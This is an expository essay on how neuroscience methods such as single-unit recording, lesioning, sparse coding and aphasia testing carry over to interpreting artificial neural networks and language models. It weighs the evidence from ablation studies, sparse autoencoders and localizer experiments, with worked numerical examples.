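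Forcing a part on gives a different result from silencing it. If A is stuck at 1, the output is 1 even when the input is 0, so A affects the output, and the same is true of B. If the output instead required both parts to be 1, silencing either part would break the circuit, and forcing one on would do nothing. Jonas and Kording only forced the chip's transistors on, so some of the 1,565 that seemed unnecessary might have stopped a game if they had been stuck off. A researcher can try every kind of intervention on a small circuit, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which ones will distinguish the possible explanations.

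Many vision networks rescale their activations using averages collected during training. An untrained network lacks these averages, so researchers who use one as a control must choose how to normalise it. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026) found that this choice can determine whether the trained or untrained network predicts V1 better. In its main planned analysis, the untrained network did worse at all four settings, but only by 0.021 to 0.045 in median correlation, which is small enough for the details of the control to matter.

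### Whether a compact explanation exists

All these tests assume that there is something fairly simple to find. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt this for networks that perform complex tasks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights, and although all of them are available, nobody can explain in comparably simple terms how it tells a cat from a dog.

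Lillicrap and Kording think people can understand a system only through a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. No such set of rules is known for Go. People have written books on good play for centuries, but any short list of rules leaves out much that matters. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which no general principle implies. A working model of human vision or language would have to contain a vast number of such facts. Engineers have made image networks smaller, but not readily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't understand even the smaller versions by reading those numbers.

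Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain as physicists describe a gas, using quantities like temperature and pressure instead of the positions of individual atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They would rather study the rules by which brains develop and learn. The genome limits how complicated these rules can be, and rules of this kind are the part of artificial networks that people understand.

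Lindsay accepts that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network, but thinks it reasonable to expect something more compact than a list of all the weights. Some evidence for this comes from "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly begins to handle new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's internal complexity typically falls at the same time, as if it had replaced a list of cases with a rule. However, the classic examples are small networks doing simple arithmetic, which is closer to noughts and crosses than to Go because there is a short rule to learn.

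Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strongest against a compact description that could replace the network, because such a description would have to include the facts about balloons. It is weaker against a description of how the network stores and retrieves those facts. The procedure for looking up a word in a dictionary fits into a sentence, even though the dictionary's contents don't. Similarly, an engineer can understand the 6502 completely without knowing anything about Donkey Kong, because the game's program is stored outside the chip. In a trained network, the same weights hold both the facts and the procedure, so researchers have to separate the two. They have had some success with particular abilities of language models, but *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that the explanations typically cover only a narrow set of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

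## Recording from single units in artificial networks

Researchers have recorded from single units in artificial networks much as Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in V1. In 2017, for example, Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict text and found a unit in it that tracked the text's sentiment.

Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of input than to others. For Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, the measure was an index modelled on those of neuroscience:

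selectivity = (preferred − mean of others) / (preferred + mean of others)

Here "preferred" is the unit's highest average activation for any class. If a unit averages 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for everything else, its selectivity is 0.6 / 1.0, or 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. An informative unit can still have a low index. In a task with ten classes, a unit with an activation of 1 for five kinds of animal and 0 for five kinds of vehicle separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is only 0.38.

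A unit's selective response to cats does not by itself establish that the unit helps the network recognise cats, just as a transistor's tuning to pixel brightness did not show that the transistor set the brightness. In an artificial network, researchers can test this by removing the unit and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising cats.

### Removing selective units

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero in three image classifiers and measured how much worse each network classified new images. If the networks relied more on selective units, selectivity and damage would be positively correlated. The correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a larger network trained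 on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed units from an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by just 0.06 points. Removing another unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

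The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test photographs per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activity so that each new axis was a random mixture of units, then removed these axes one at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when the researchers removed real units, so the specialisation belongs to the units and does not come only from picking the largest loss.

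Zhou and colleagues call selectivity a reasonably good predictor of this damage. Barrett and colleagues, who include Morcos, accept the result but put the correlation at only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a selective unit does not show whether the network needed to learn one, because the rest of the network learned its weights with that unit in place. Other units may also carry the same information and mask the effect of the removal. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some features represented in several units.

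Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided both problems by changing selectivity during training. They minimised

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

so that a negative α penalised selective units and a positive α rewarded them. On Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, an α of −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With selectivity down to 0.12, accuracy was back where it had started, and further reductions made it worse. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting.

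The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. A weighted sum of several units' activations, called a direction in activation space, can respond to cats even if no single unit does. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective directions and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they were about as selective as in an ordinary network. This is unsurprising, since a network has to separate the classes somewhere before its output, but it means that the networks still had some selectivity.

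The timing of the intervention may also matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units are important for learning during the first few passes through the training data.

### Units that detect parts of a scene

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for units that respond to things within a picture, such as snow or airplanes. For each unit, they marked the regions of the test photographs where its activation was in its top 1%. They then compared these regions with the regions that another network had labelled as snow, airplane and so on:

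overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

If a unit's regions cover 30 pixels, the snow covers 50 and they share 20, together they cover 60 pixels and the overlap is 20 / 60, or 0.33. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to classify scenes, the 512 units matched 51 classes of object, although the training labels were only for scenes. One unit alone distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different set of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

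Bau and colleagues then removed the units that, when removed individually, most reduced the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The intact network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. Removing those four units cut this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to chance. Accuracy over all the scene classes barely changed.

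In this experiment, the researchers picked units for their importance and then found that these units responded to sensible things, so it does not show that a unit picked for its selectivity will be important. Their experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches comes closer to testing that. They removed the 20 units that best matched trees, which cut the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but hardly ever to trees or the sky.

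Units like these also suggest that the class selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues is too narrow. A snow detector helps the network recognize several kinds of scene, so its selectivity for any one class may be modest. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the clearest meanings tended to be important for many classes. Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged that they tested selectivity for classes, not features such as snow.

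### Where the findings conflict

Most of these findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the result that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it, while their own result concerns damage to particular classes. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can work with much less selectivity than it normally learns, but ordinary networks could still rely on the selective units they have.

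Researchers disagree about whether selective units are a good place to start. Zhou and colleagues call interpreting them "necessary and meaningful", while Leavitt and Morcos would rather study activity distributed across many units. Lindsay is also sceptical, and suggests that neuroscience came to emphasise single-cell tuning partly because experimenters could once record only one neuron at a time. The evidence supports treating the cat unit's selectivity as a good reason to remove the unit and check the network's accuracy on cats, but not as a substitute for that check.

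### Two units, three features

Single units can mislead because one unit may respond to several unrelated things and one thing may be spread over several units. Both happen in a layer of just two units that has to represent three features:

| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Someone recording from Unit 1 would probably call it a cat unit, with a selectivity of 0.48. No one would find a tree unit, because the network doesn't have one. But removing Unit 1 also ruins the network's representation of trees, which becomes (0, 0.7) and looks like a faint car.

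The next layer can still distinguish all three. Let a and b be the activations of Units 1 and 2. A unit that computes 0.7a + 0.7b − 0.8 and sets negative results to zero has an activation of 0.18 for a tree and zero for a cat or a car. Similarly, a unit that computes a − b detects cats, and one that computes b − a detects cars. The scheme fails when a cat and a car appear together. Units 1 and 2 are then both at 1, so the tree detector responds strongly and the other two do not respond.

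The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, large networks use it extensively to learn more features than they have units, which is possible because any one input contains only a few of the features. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses a simple case mathematically. The hypothesis would explain why so many units respond to unrelated things, but it is not the only possible explanation. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that a network with enough units for all its features can still have units that respond to several features, for instance if the features lie at an angle to the units.

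Neuroscientists have found the same problem in brains. Barrett and colleagues cite several studies in which clearly tuned neurons were relatively uncommon, while neurons with ambiguous tuning carried a good deal of information about the task, especially when researchers analysed them together.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The usual remedy for mixed units comes from sparse coding, a theory of the visual cortex. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked how a set of neurons could represent natural images if only a few were active at a time. They described each small patch of an image as a sum of patterns, and had a computer find patterns that could reproduce the patches accurately using only a few for each patch. The patterns it found were edges at particular positions and angles, much like those that excite the cells Hubel and Wiesel had recorded in V1.

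A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same mathematics to a network's activations, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, leaving the original network unchanged. A common version minimises

‖x − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

where x is the list of activations in the layer, each dⱼ is a direction, and zⱼ, which is never negative, is how strongly that direction is present. The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity and so keeps most of the z's at zero. An SAE typically has many times more directions than the layer has units, and researchers call each direction, with its z, a feature.

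Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions in the table. It could exactly rebuild a tree's activations from 0.7 of the cat direction plus 0.7 of the car direction, with a penalty of 1.4λ, or from the tree direction alone, with a penalty of λ. The second has the lower penalty, so the SAE uses the tree direction. It would also use the tree direction for a cat beside a car. If two features always occur together in the training data, an SAE has no basis for separating them.

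In the original theory of sparse coding, the z's stood for neurons, so the theory explained why single neurons are selective. The z's in an SAE instead belong to a layer that the researchers added, and the network's own units supply x. A feature is therefore a hypothesis about how the network represents something, and researchers have to test it against the network.

### How well the features hold up

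One check is to train the SAE twice, changing only the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this on one layer of Llama 3 8B with SAEs of 131,000 features, and only about 30% of the features appeared in both. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

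Researchers can also test SAEs on artificial data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. However, three found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were the most common ones.

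For a real language model, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some weights at or near random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely researchers could edit the model's behaviour with them. In one of these versions, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. But a score that hardly changes under such a restriction is weak evidence that the SAE has found the right directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem when the language model itself is random.

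The amount of training data affects reproducibility more than it affects the usual scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the reference, but in one set of experiments only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

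The most favourable evidence comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). They assume that a model has a fixed set of underlying features and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Features in a small SAE should then reappear in larger ones. In two models that turn text into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in 4,000-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE tested, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, whereas principal component analysis, an older method, mostly found no shared features across collections.

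These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs recover common features first, and a small SAE has room for few others. A large SAE contains many rare features, which could explain why so few of Paulo and Belrose's features reappeared. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the studies used different models and different criteria for a match. It suggests that a feature is more trustworthy if it is common and appears in several SAEs. Even a reproducible feature may reflect a regularity in the text that the model barely uses. Testing this requires an intervention, as it does for a single unit.

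### Sparse autoencoders and brain recordings

Neuroscientists have begun to use SAEs on brain data. In *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained SAEs directly on fMRI responses from eight people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. For each pattern of activity that an SAE found, they collected the photographs that evoked it most strongly and had AI models check which of some 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth", those photographs shared. They counted a concept as found if it fitted at least one pattern well enough, and compared SAEs with older ways of dividing up the activity:

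| Method | Concepts found, measured scans only | With predicted scans added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal component analysis | 20 | 78 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 19 | 61 |
| Independent component analysis | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

An SAE produces many patterns, and each is another chance to match a concept. That can't be the whole explanation, because the roughly 40,000 voxels per person matched far fewer concepts. The second column is harder to interpret because the extra scans were an encoding model's predictions for 120,000 photographs that nobody in the scanner had seen, so some of the additional concepts may come from that model. However, Wasserman and colleagues did check their explanations against measured scans.

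The patterns included some for surfing and tooth-brushing in an area known for responding to bodies. People shared many of the concepts found in each area, but the overlap between pairs of people was significantly above chance in only two of the nine areas tested. The overlap across all eight people was above chance in six. Wasserman and colleagues say targeted experiments are needed to confirm the new patterns. The results also can't show whether single neurons respond to more than one thing, because a voxel pools so many neurons that it would respond to many things even if each neuron responded to only one.

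Other researchers apply the SAE only to the language model, not to the brain recordings. *Back to the Feature* used ECoG recordings of people listening to a story. At first, much the same raw activations from the model seemed to predict the recordings across brain areas and moments. The researchers then replaced the activations with SAE features and used a form of regression that gives most features a weight of zero. This time, the features that predicted an area in the temporal lobe differed from those that predicted one in the frontal lobe, and the predictive features also differed before and after a word began. The raw activations had not shown these differences because they came from mixed units.

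This result is more informative than a single brain score because it suggests what in the model makes the predictions accurate. It is still open to the confounds that affect any encoding model, such as word rate. If a second SAE, trained from different random weights, can share as few as 30% of its features with the first, the features that seem to distinguish two brain areas may also differ between the two SAEs. Repeating the analysis with several SAEs would show which features are stable.

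## Lesioning artificial networks

For more than a century, neurologists have inferred what a part of the brain does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. Researchers apply the same reasoning when they remove one unit from an image network and test the network's accuracy. They now also remove whole groups of units from language models, and some score the damaged models with tests based on those for stroke patients. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they make the lesion, how they choose the units and which other abilities they test.

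### Zeros, averages and swaps

A unit always has some activation, so researchers remove it by replacing that activation with another number, usually zero. They can instead use the unit's average activation over many inputs or, in activation patching, its activation for one different input.

Suppose a unit's activation is always 5, so it carries no information about the input. A unit in the next layer adds this 5 to a signal that ranges from 0 to 1, then subtracts 5. Setting the first unit to zero makes the second unit's sum negative every time, which silences the second unit and blocks the signal. Replacing the first unit's activation with its average changes nothing. A researcher who only set the unit to zero would wrongly conclude that it carried information the task needs.

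Replacing a unit's value with its average can mislead too. Suppose another unit is at 10 when the subject of a sentence is singular and at 0 when it is plural. Its average is 5, a value that the later layers never received in training. Swapping in the 0 from a sentence with a plural subject gives them a value they did receive in training, but one that indicates the wrong number. If the model then continues "The key" with "are", the unit carries information about number. But a swap tests only what differs between the two inputs. If the unit is at 10 for both, the swap does nothing, even if the later layers depend on that 10.

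Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, prefer swapping activations to setting them to zero, because activations are seldom zero. When a zero lesion harms performance, the cause may be either the unit's importance or the unusual value. They add that zero lesions show only which units are necessary for a task, not which are sufficient.

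### What a double dissociation shows

A patient who can no longer name objects but can still do arithmetic shows a single dissociation. This is weak evidence that the brain handles the two abilities separately, because naming might just be the first to fail after any damage. A second patient who can name objects but not do arithmetic would rule out that explanation. Neurologists call the combination a double dissociation and have often taken it as a sign of separate systems.

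A hypothetical network of ten units shows why that goes too far. Task A uses units 1–6 and task B uses units 5–10. Accuracy on each task is 95% when the network is intact and drops by 15 percentage points for each of the task's units that is removed.

| Units removed | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 1 and 2 | 65% | 95% |
| 9 and 10 | 95% | 65% |
| 5 and 6 | 65% | 65% |

Removing units 1 and 2 harms only task A, and removing units 9 and 10 harms only task B. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though each task shares a third of its units with the other. A double dissociation shows that each task depends on something the other does not, but the two can still overlap considerably.

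Random lesions would usually expose the overlap or at least blur the dissociation, since only 12 of the 45 possible pairs of units harm just one task. But researchers rarely lesion at random. If they remove units that respond much more to A than to B, they will choose from units 1–4 and leave units 5 and 6 intact. This selection makes a clean dissociation likely regardless of the overlap.

Spare copies of a function can hide that a task needs it, as in the example from Méloux and colleagues. If units 11 and 12 take over whenever units 1 and 2 are silent, removing units 1 and 2 leaves task A at 95%, even if the task depends on what they compute. A spare copy can also create a false dissociation. Suppose both pairs compute whether a noun is plural, which both tasks require, but task A can use only units 1 and 2 and task B can use only units 11 and 12. Removing units 1 and 2 then harms task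 A and spares task B, although both tasks depend on the same function.

Crossed deficits have also appeared in real networks without separate modules. David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced them in 1993 by damaging a small network to varying degrees, as Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) recall in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) reports lesions to two groups of units in one 650-unit layer of a small recurrent network. Removing nine "controller" units harmed next-word prediction more than removing random units did, while removing ten "integrator" units harmed it less. The pattern reversed for the last word of a sentence. The two groups contributed differently to the same task, so the crossed pattern did not require two separate abilities.

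Statistical tests can also make a single dissociation look like a double one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes removing Chinese-selective and English-selective units from 17 language models. Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English units had no clear selective effect in 12 of them. The sum of the two selective effects was still significantly positive in all 17. If removing the Chinese units harms Chinese by 0.5 more than English, and removing the English units harms both equally, the sum is 0.5 even though only one of the two lesions is selective. Measuring the units' importance in another way reversed the asymmetry between the languages.

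### A language localizer for language models

Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a localizer that contrasts sentences with lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localizer to 18 language models. They presented 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, recorded activations after every block of layers, and ranked the units by how reliably they responded more to sentences than to non-words. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 131,072 units at these points, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

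Ten of the models were tested on grammar and general language understanding after their top language units were set to zero. Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. Removing 1% caused obvious damage. Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after a random 1% of its units were removed. When its language units were removed instead, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

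This establishes that the language units matter more than random ones, but not that they are specific to language. People with damage confined to the language network can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models show no such dissociation. A language model receives every task as text, so a lesion that stops it from understanding sentences also stops it from doing any other task.

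Hanna and colleagues object that the localizer probably picked out units because their activations were large, and that setting such units to zero would have ruined the models whether or not the units had anything to do with language. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding these values imprecisely can ruin a model. But AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-value, which divides the difference between a unit's responses to sentences and non-words by its variability, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would leave its rank unchanged. Still, a unit with unusually large activations that also responded consistently to sentences would rank high, and a random 1% of units would probably miss it. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would be a better test than setting it to zero.

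### Localizers for reasoning about minds and numbers

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain networks. One is active when people reason about what others believe, an ability called theory of mind. The other, the multiple demand network, is active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including arithmetic. Removing the corresponding units produced the expected deficits in theory of mind in only four of ten models, and in mathematics in only three.

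A larger test by some of the same researchers had more discouraging results. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, studied 11 language models and five that also take images. Their theory of mind localizer contrasted ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph or map is out of date. Their mathematics localizer contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They set the 1% most responsive units to zero and compared the damage with the damage from removing random units or the least active ones.

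Removing the most responsive units did no more harm than the control lesions on any of six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more harm. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, removing the mathematics units did more harm than removing the theory of mind units. The lesioning method may explain part of this, but not why the mathematics units mattered more for theory of mind. Activations at these points in a model can be negative, so the "least active" units may have been far from zero, and setting them to zero would then have changed them a lot.

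One possible fault is the small number of stories, so Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, built localizers from 1,400 items, most of them written by GPT-5 and patterned on materials from brain-imaging studies. They wanted to know whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. They lesioned 20 models. The control units were those whose responses to the two kinds of item had differed least.

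Averaged over models and localizers, removing the theory of mind units lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control lesion did. However, most of the drop was not specific to removing those units. On the scale of the statistical model, performance fell by 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than with the control lesion. General language ability did not clearly fall, but the results also did not show that pragmatics suffered more than general language did. The localizer based on communicative intentions, which seemed especially relevant to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect.

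Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared mechanisms "suggestive", which seems right. A lesion can harm two abilities without removing anything they share. In the ten-unit network, removing units 1 and 10 harms both tasks, although neither unit serves both. Lesioning the units selected by two of the most effective localizers also harmed entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds an apple. Understanding stories about false beliefs usually requires this too, so the units may be used to track objects and places rather than mental states.

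### Choosing units by their effect on the answer

A localizer picks out units by how they respond, which may have little to do with what they contribute. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead estimated each unit's effect on the model's answer. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored each unit as

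importance ≈ (difference in activation) × (effect on the answer per unit of activation)

If a unit's activation differs by 3 between the two problems, and each increase of 1 shifts the model's preference between the answers by 0.1, the unit's estimated effect is 0.3. The researchers estimated these effects for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they then lesioned the top 0.1% of units by estimated effect, replacing their activations with those from the other problem in each pair, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

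| Units chosen for | Drop in accuracy, same domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are double dissociations between every domain and the rest, and they were similar whether the researchers used zeros or averages. Models without their language units made grammatical errors but could still largely reason, unlike the models in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the other domains but did not separate different kinds of reasoning. Vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to explain the finer divisions.

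However, the method may miss units that many tasks share, like units 5 and 6 in the ten-unit network. Any unit with the same activation for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 gets a score of zero, even if the model uses it to read digits or recognise addition in both problems. The study therefore gives good evidence that the units that distinguish one answer from another differ between domains, but less evidence about how much of the rest of the model the domains share.

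Hanna and colleagues took the test of sufficiency further. They looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task when swapped-in activations replace everything else. They measured how well a circuit does this as

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the intact model's performance, m_C is the circuit's, and m_∅ is the model's performance when it receives only the altered input. If these are 0.80, 0.56 and −0.80, F is 1.36 / 1.60, or 0.85, the minimum they required. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as recalling a capital city.

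Circuits for different tasks had few connections in common, even within language. Of all the connections in either of two circuits, the median share found in both was 15% when both tasks were about form, and 11% when one was about form and the other about use. By this measure, the models have no single language network. But a circuit for one task about form usually performed the other tasks about form better than tasks about use. Two abilities can therefore look more or less separate depending on whether researchers compare the circuits' connections or their performance.

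### Aphasia tests for damaged models

Benchmark accuracy can show that a lesion has harmed a network, but not much about the kind of harm. Researchers can describe the harm more precisely using the symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, for example, speech becomes halting and fragmentary, while in Wernicke's aphasia it stays fluent but makes little sense.

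Roll and colleagues damaged five language models of about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one component of one layer. They then gave the models prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinical test adapted for systems that only read and write. It covers connected writing, word comprehension, sentence comprehension and repetition. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each response for 21 symptoms, a method the test's developers had checked against experts on 561 texts. The researchers compared 112,426 responses, collected across 2,528 lesions, with 6,000 responses from people, five-sixths of whom had aphasia.

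| Symptom | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Failure to find words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In the texts that clinicians had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three in models. Of the 306 human texts, 50 fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues found lesions that resembled one type of human aphasia more than another, as earlier studies had reported, but the differences were much larger than the resemblances.

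The effects of the lesions did depend on which part of the model was damaged. Damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, more often made the text vague, formulaic or off-topic. Damage to attention, which carries information between words, more often caused problems with fluency and word forms. This difference was small, but it appeared in all three model families and also when the researchers replaced weights with their averages.

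*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for lesions that produce a particular type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It distinguished between healthy speech, three classes of aphasia and "model scrambles", which are machine-like nonsense such as stray brackets. It classified 83% of held-out transcripts correctly.

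They then silenced attention heads, the separate parts that make up an attention layer. They ranked the heads by how much silencing each one alone made the model's story look like the target aphasia, and silenced more and more of them until the classifier's probability passed 0.5. They then restored every head they could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 54 of the 66 combinations of 11 models, two stories and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's), and produced scrambles in the other 12. Experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

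To see how the effects of silencing the heads combined, the researchers restored them while the model read the prompt. Restoring all of them undid 53 of the 54 lesions. A median of 83% of the heads in a lesion could each undo it when restored alone, but the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambles and only 13% as healthy. The researchers conclude that an aphasia-like answer depends on silencing nearly all of these heads together. Their search partly guaranteed this, because it kept only heads whose restoration would take the answer below the threshold. The large share of scrambles is more informative, since it suggests that the aphasia-like answers were fragile.

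The lesions were also specific to the prompt. When the researchers gave models with Broca or Wernicke lesions the other story or the writing prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia, although language was usually impaired. A person with Broca's aphasia has it regardless of the topic. The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and story shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. The search evidently found ways to get one answer classified as the intended aphasia, rather than finding the parts of a model responsible for grammar or meaning.

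### Projecting a model's errors onto stroke patients

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, used brain scans as well as symptoms. Their data covered picture naming by 214 stroke patients with aphasia and sentence completion by 184. They used regressions to predict the amount of damage in 24 brain regions from each patient's mix of errors, such as saying "goat" for "sheep" or giving no answer.

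They then damaged a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts pictures, by multiplying weights in one layer by random noise (w′ = w(1 + ε)), and gave it the same tests. For each version of the damage, they used the regressions to predict a brain lesion from the model's errors, and compared it with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The predicted lesion matched these patients better than five random patients in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions. The average gain in correlation was small: 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

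Even a large gain would reveal little about how the language model is organised. The researchers had fitted the regressions to these same patients, so the regressions already captured which damage goes with which errors. Any mixture of errors within the human range, even an invented one, should produce a predicted lesion like those of patients with similar errors. The comparison doesn't take into account which layer the researchers had damaged. The same limitation applies to their finding that errors of meaning predicted damage to one language pathway in the brain and errors of sound predicted damage to another. Running invented error profiles through the regressions would show how much of the result depends on the language model.

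Fridriksson and colleagues do not claim that the model and the brain share mechanisms, and they show how the same symptom can have different causes. A patient who gives no answer has often failed to retrieve a word while still trying to do the task, whereas a heavily damaged model may produce nothing because its word probabilities have collapsed. Repetition is another example. Roll and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next word, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that some intact models get stuck in loops when they choose words this way. A loop may therefore come from the method of choosing words instead of from the lesion.

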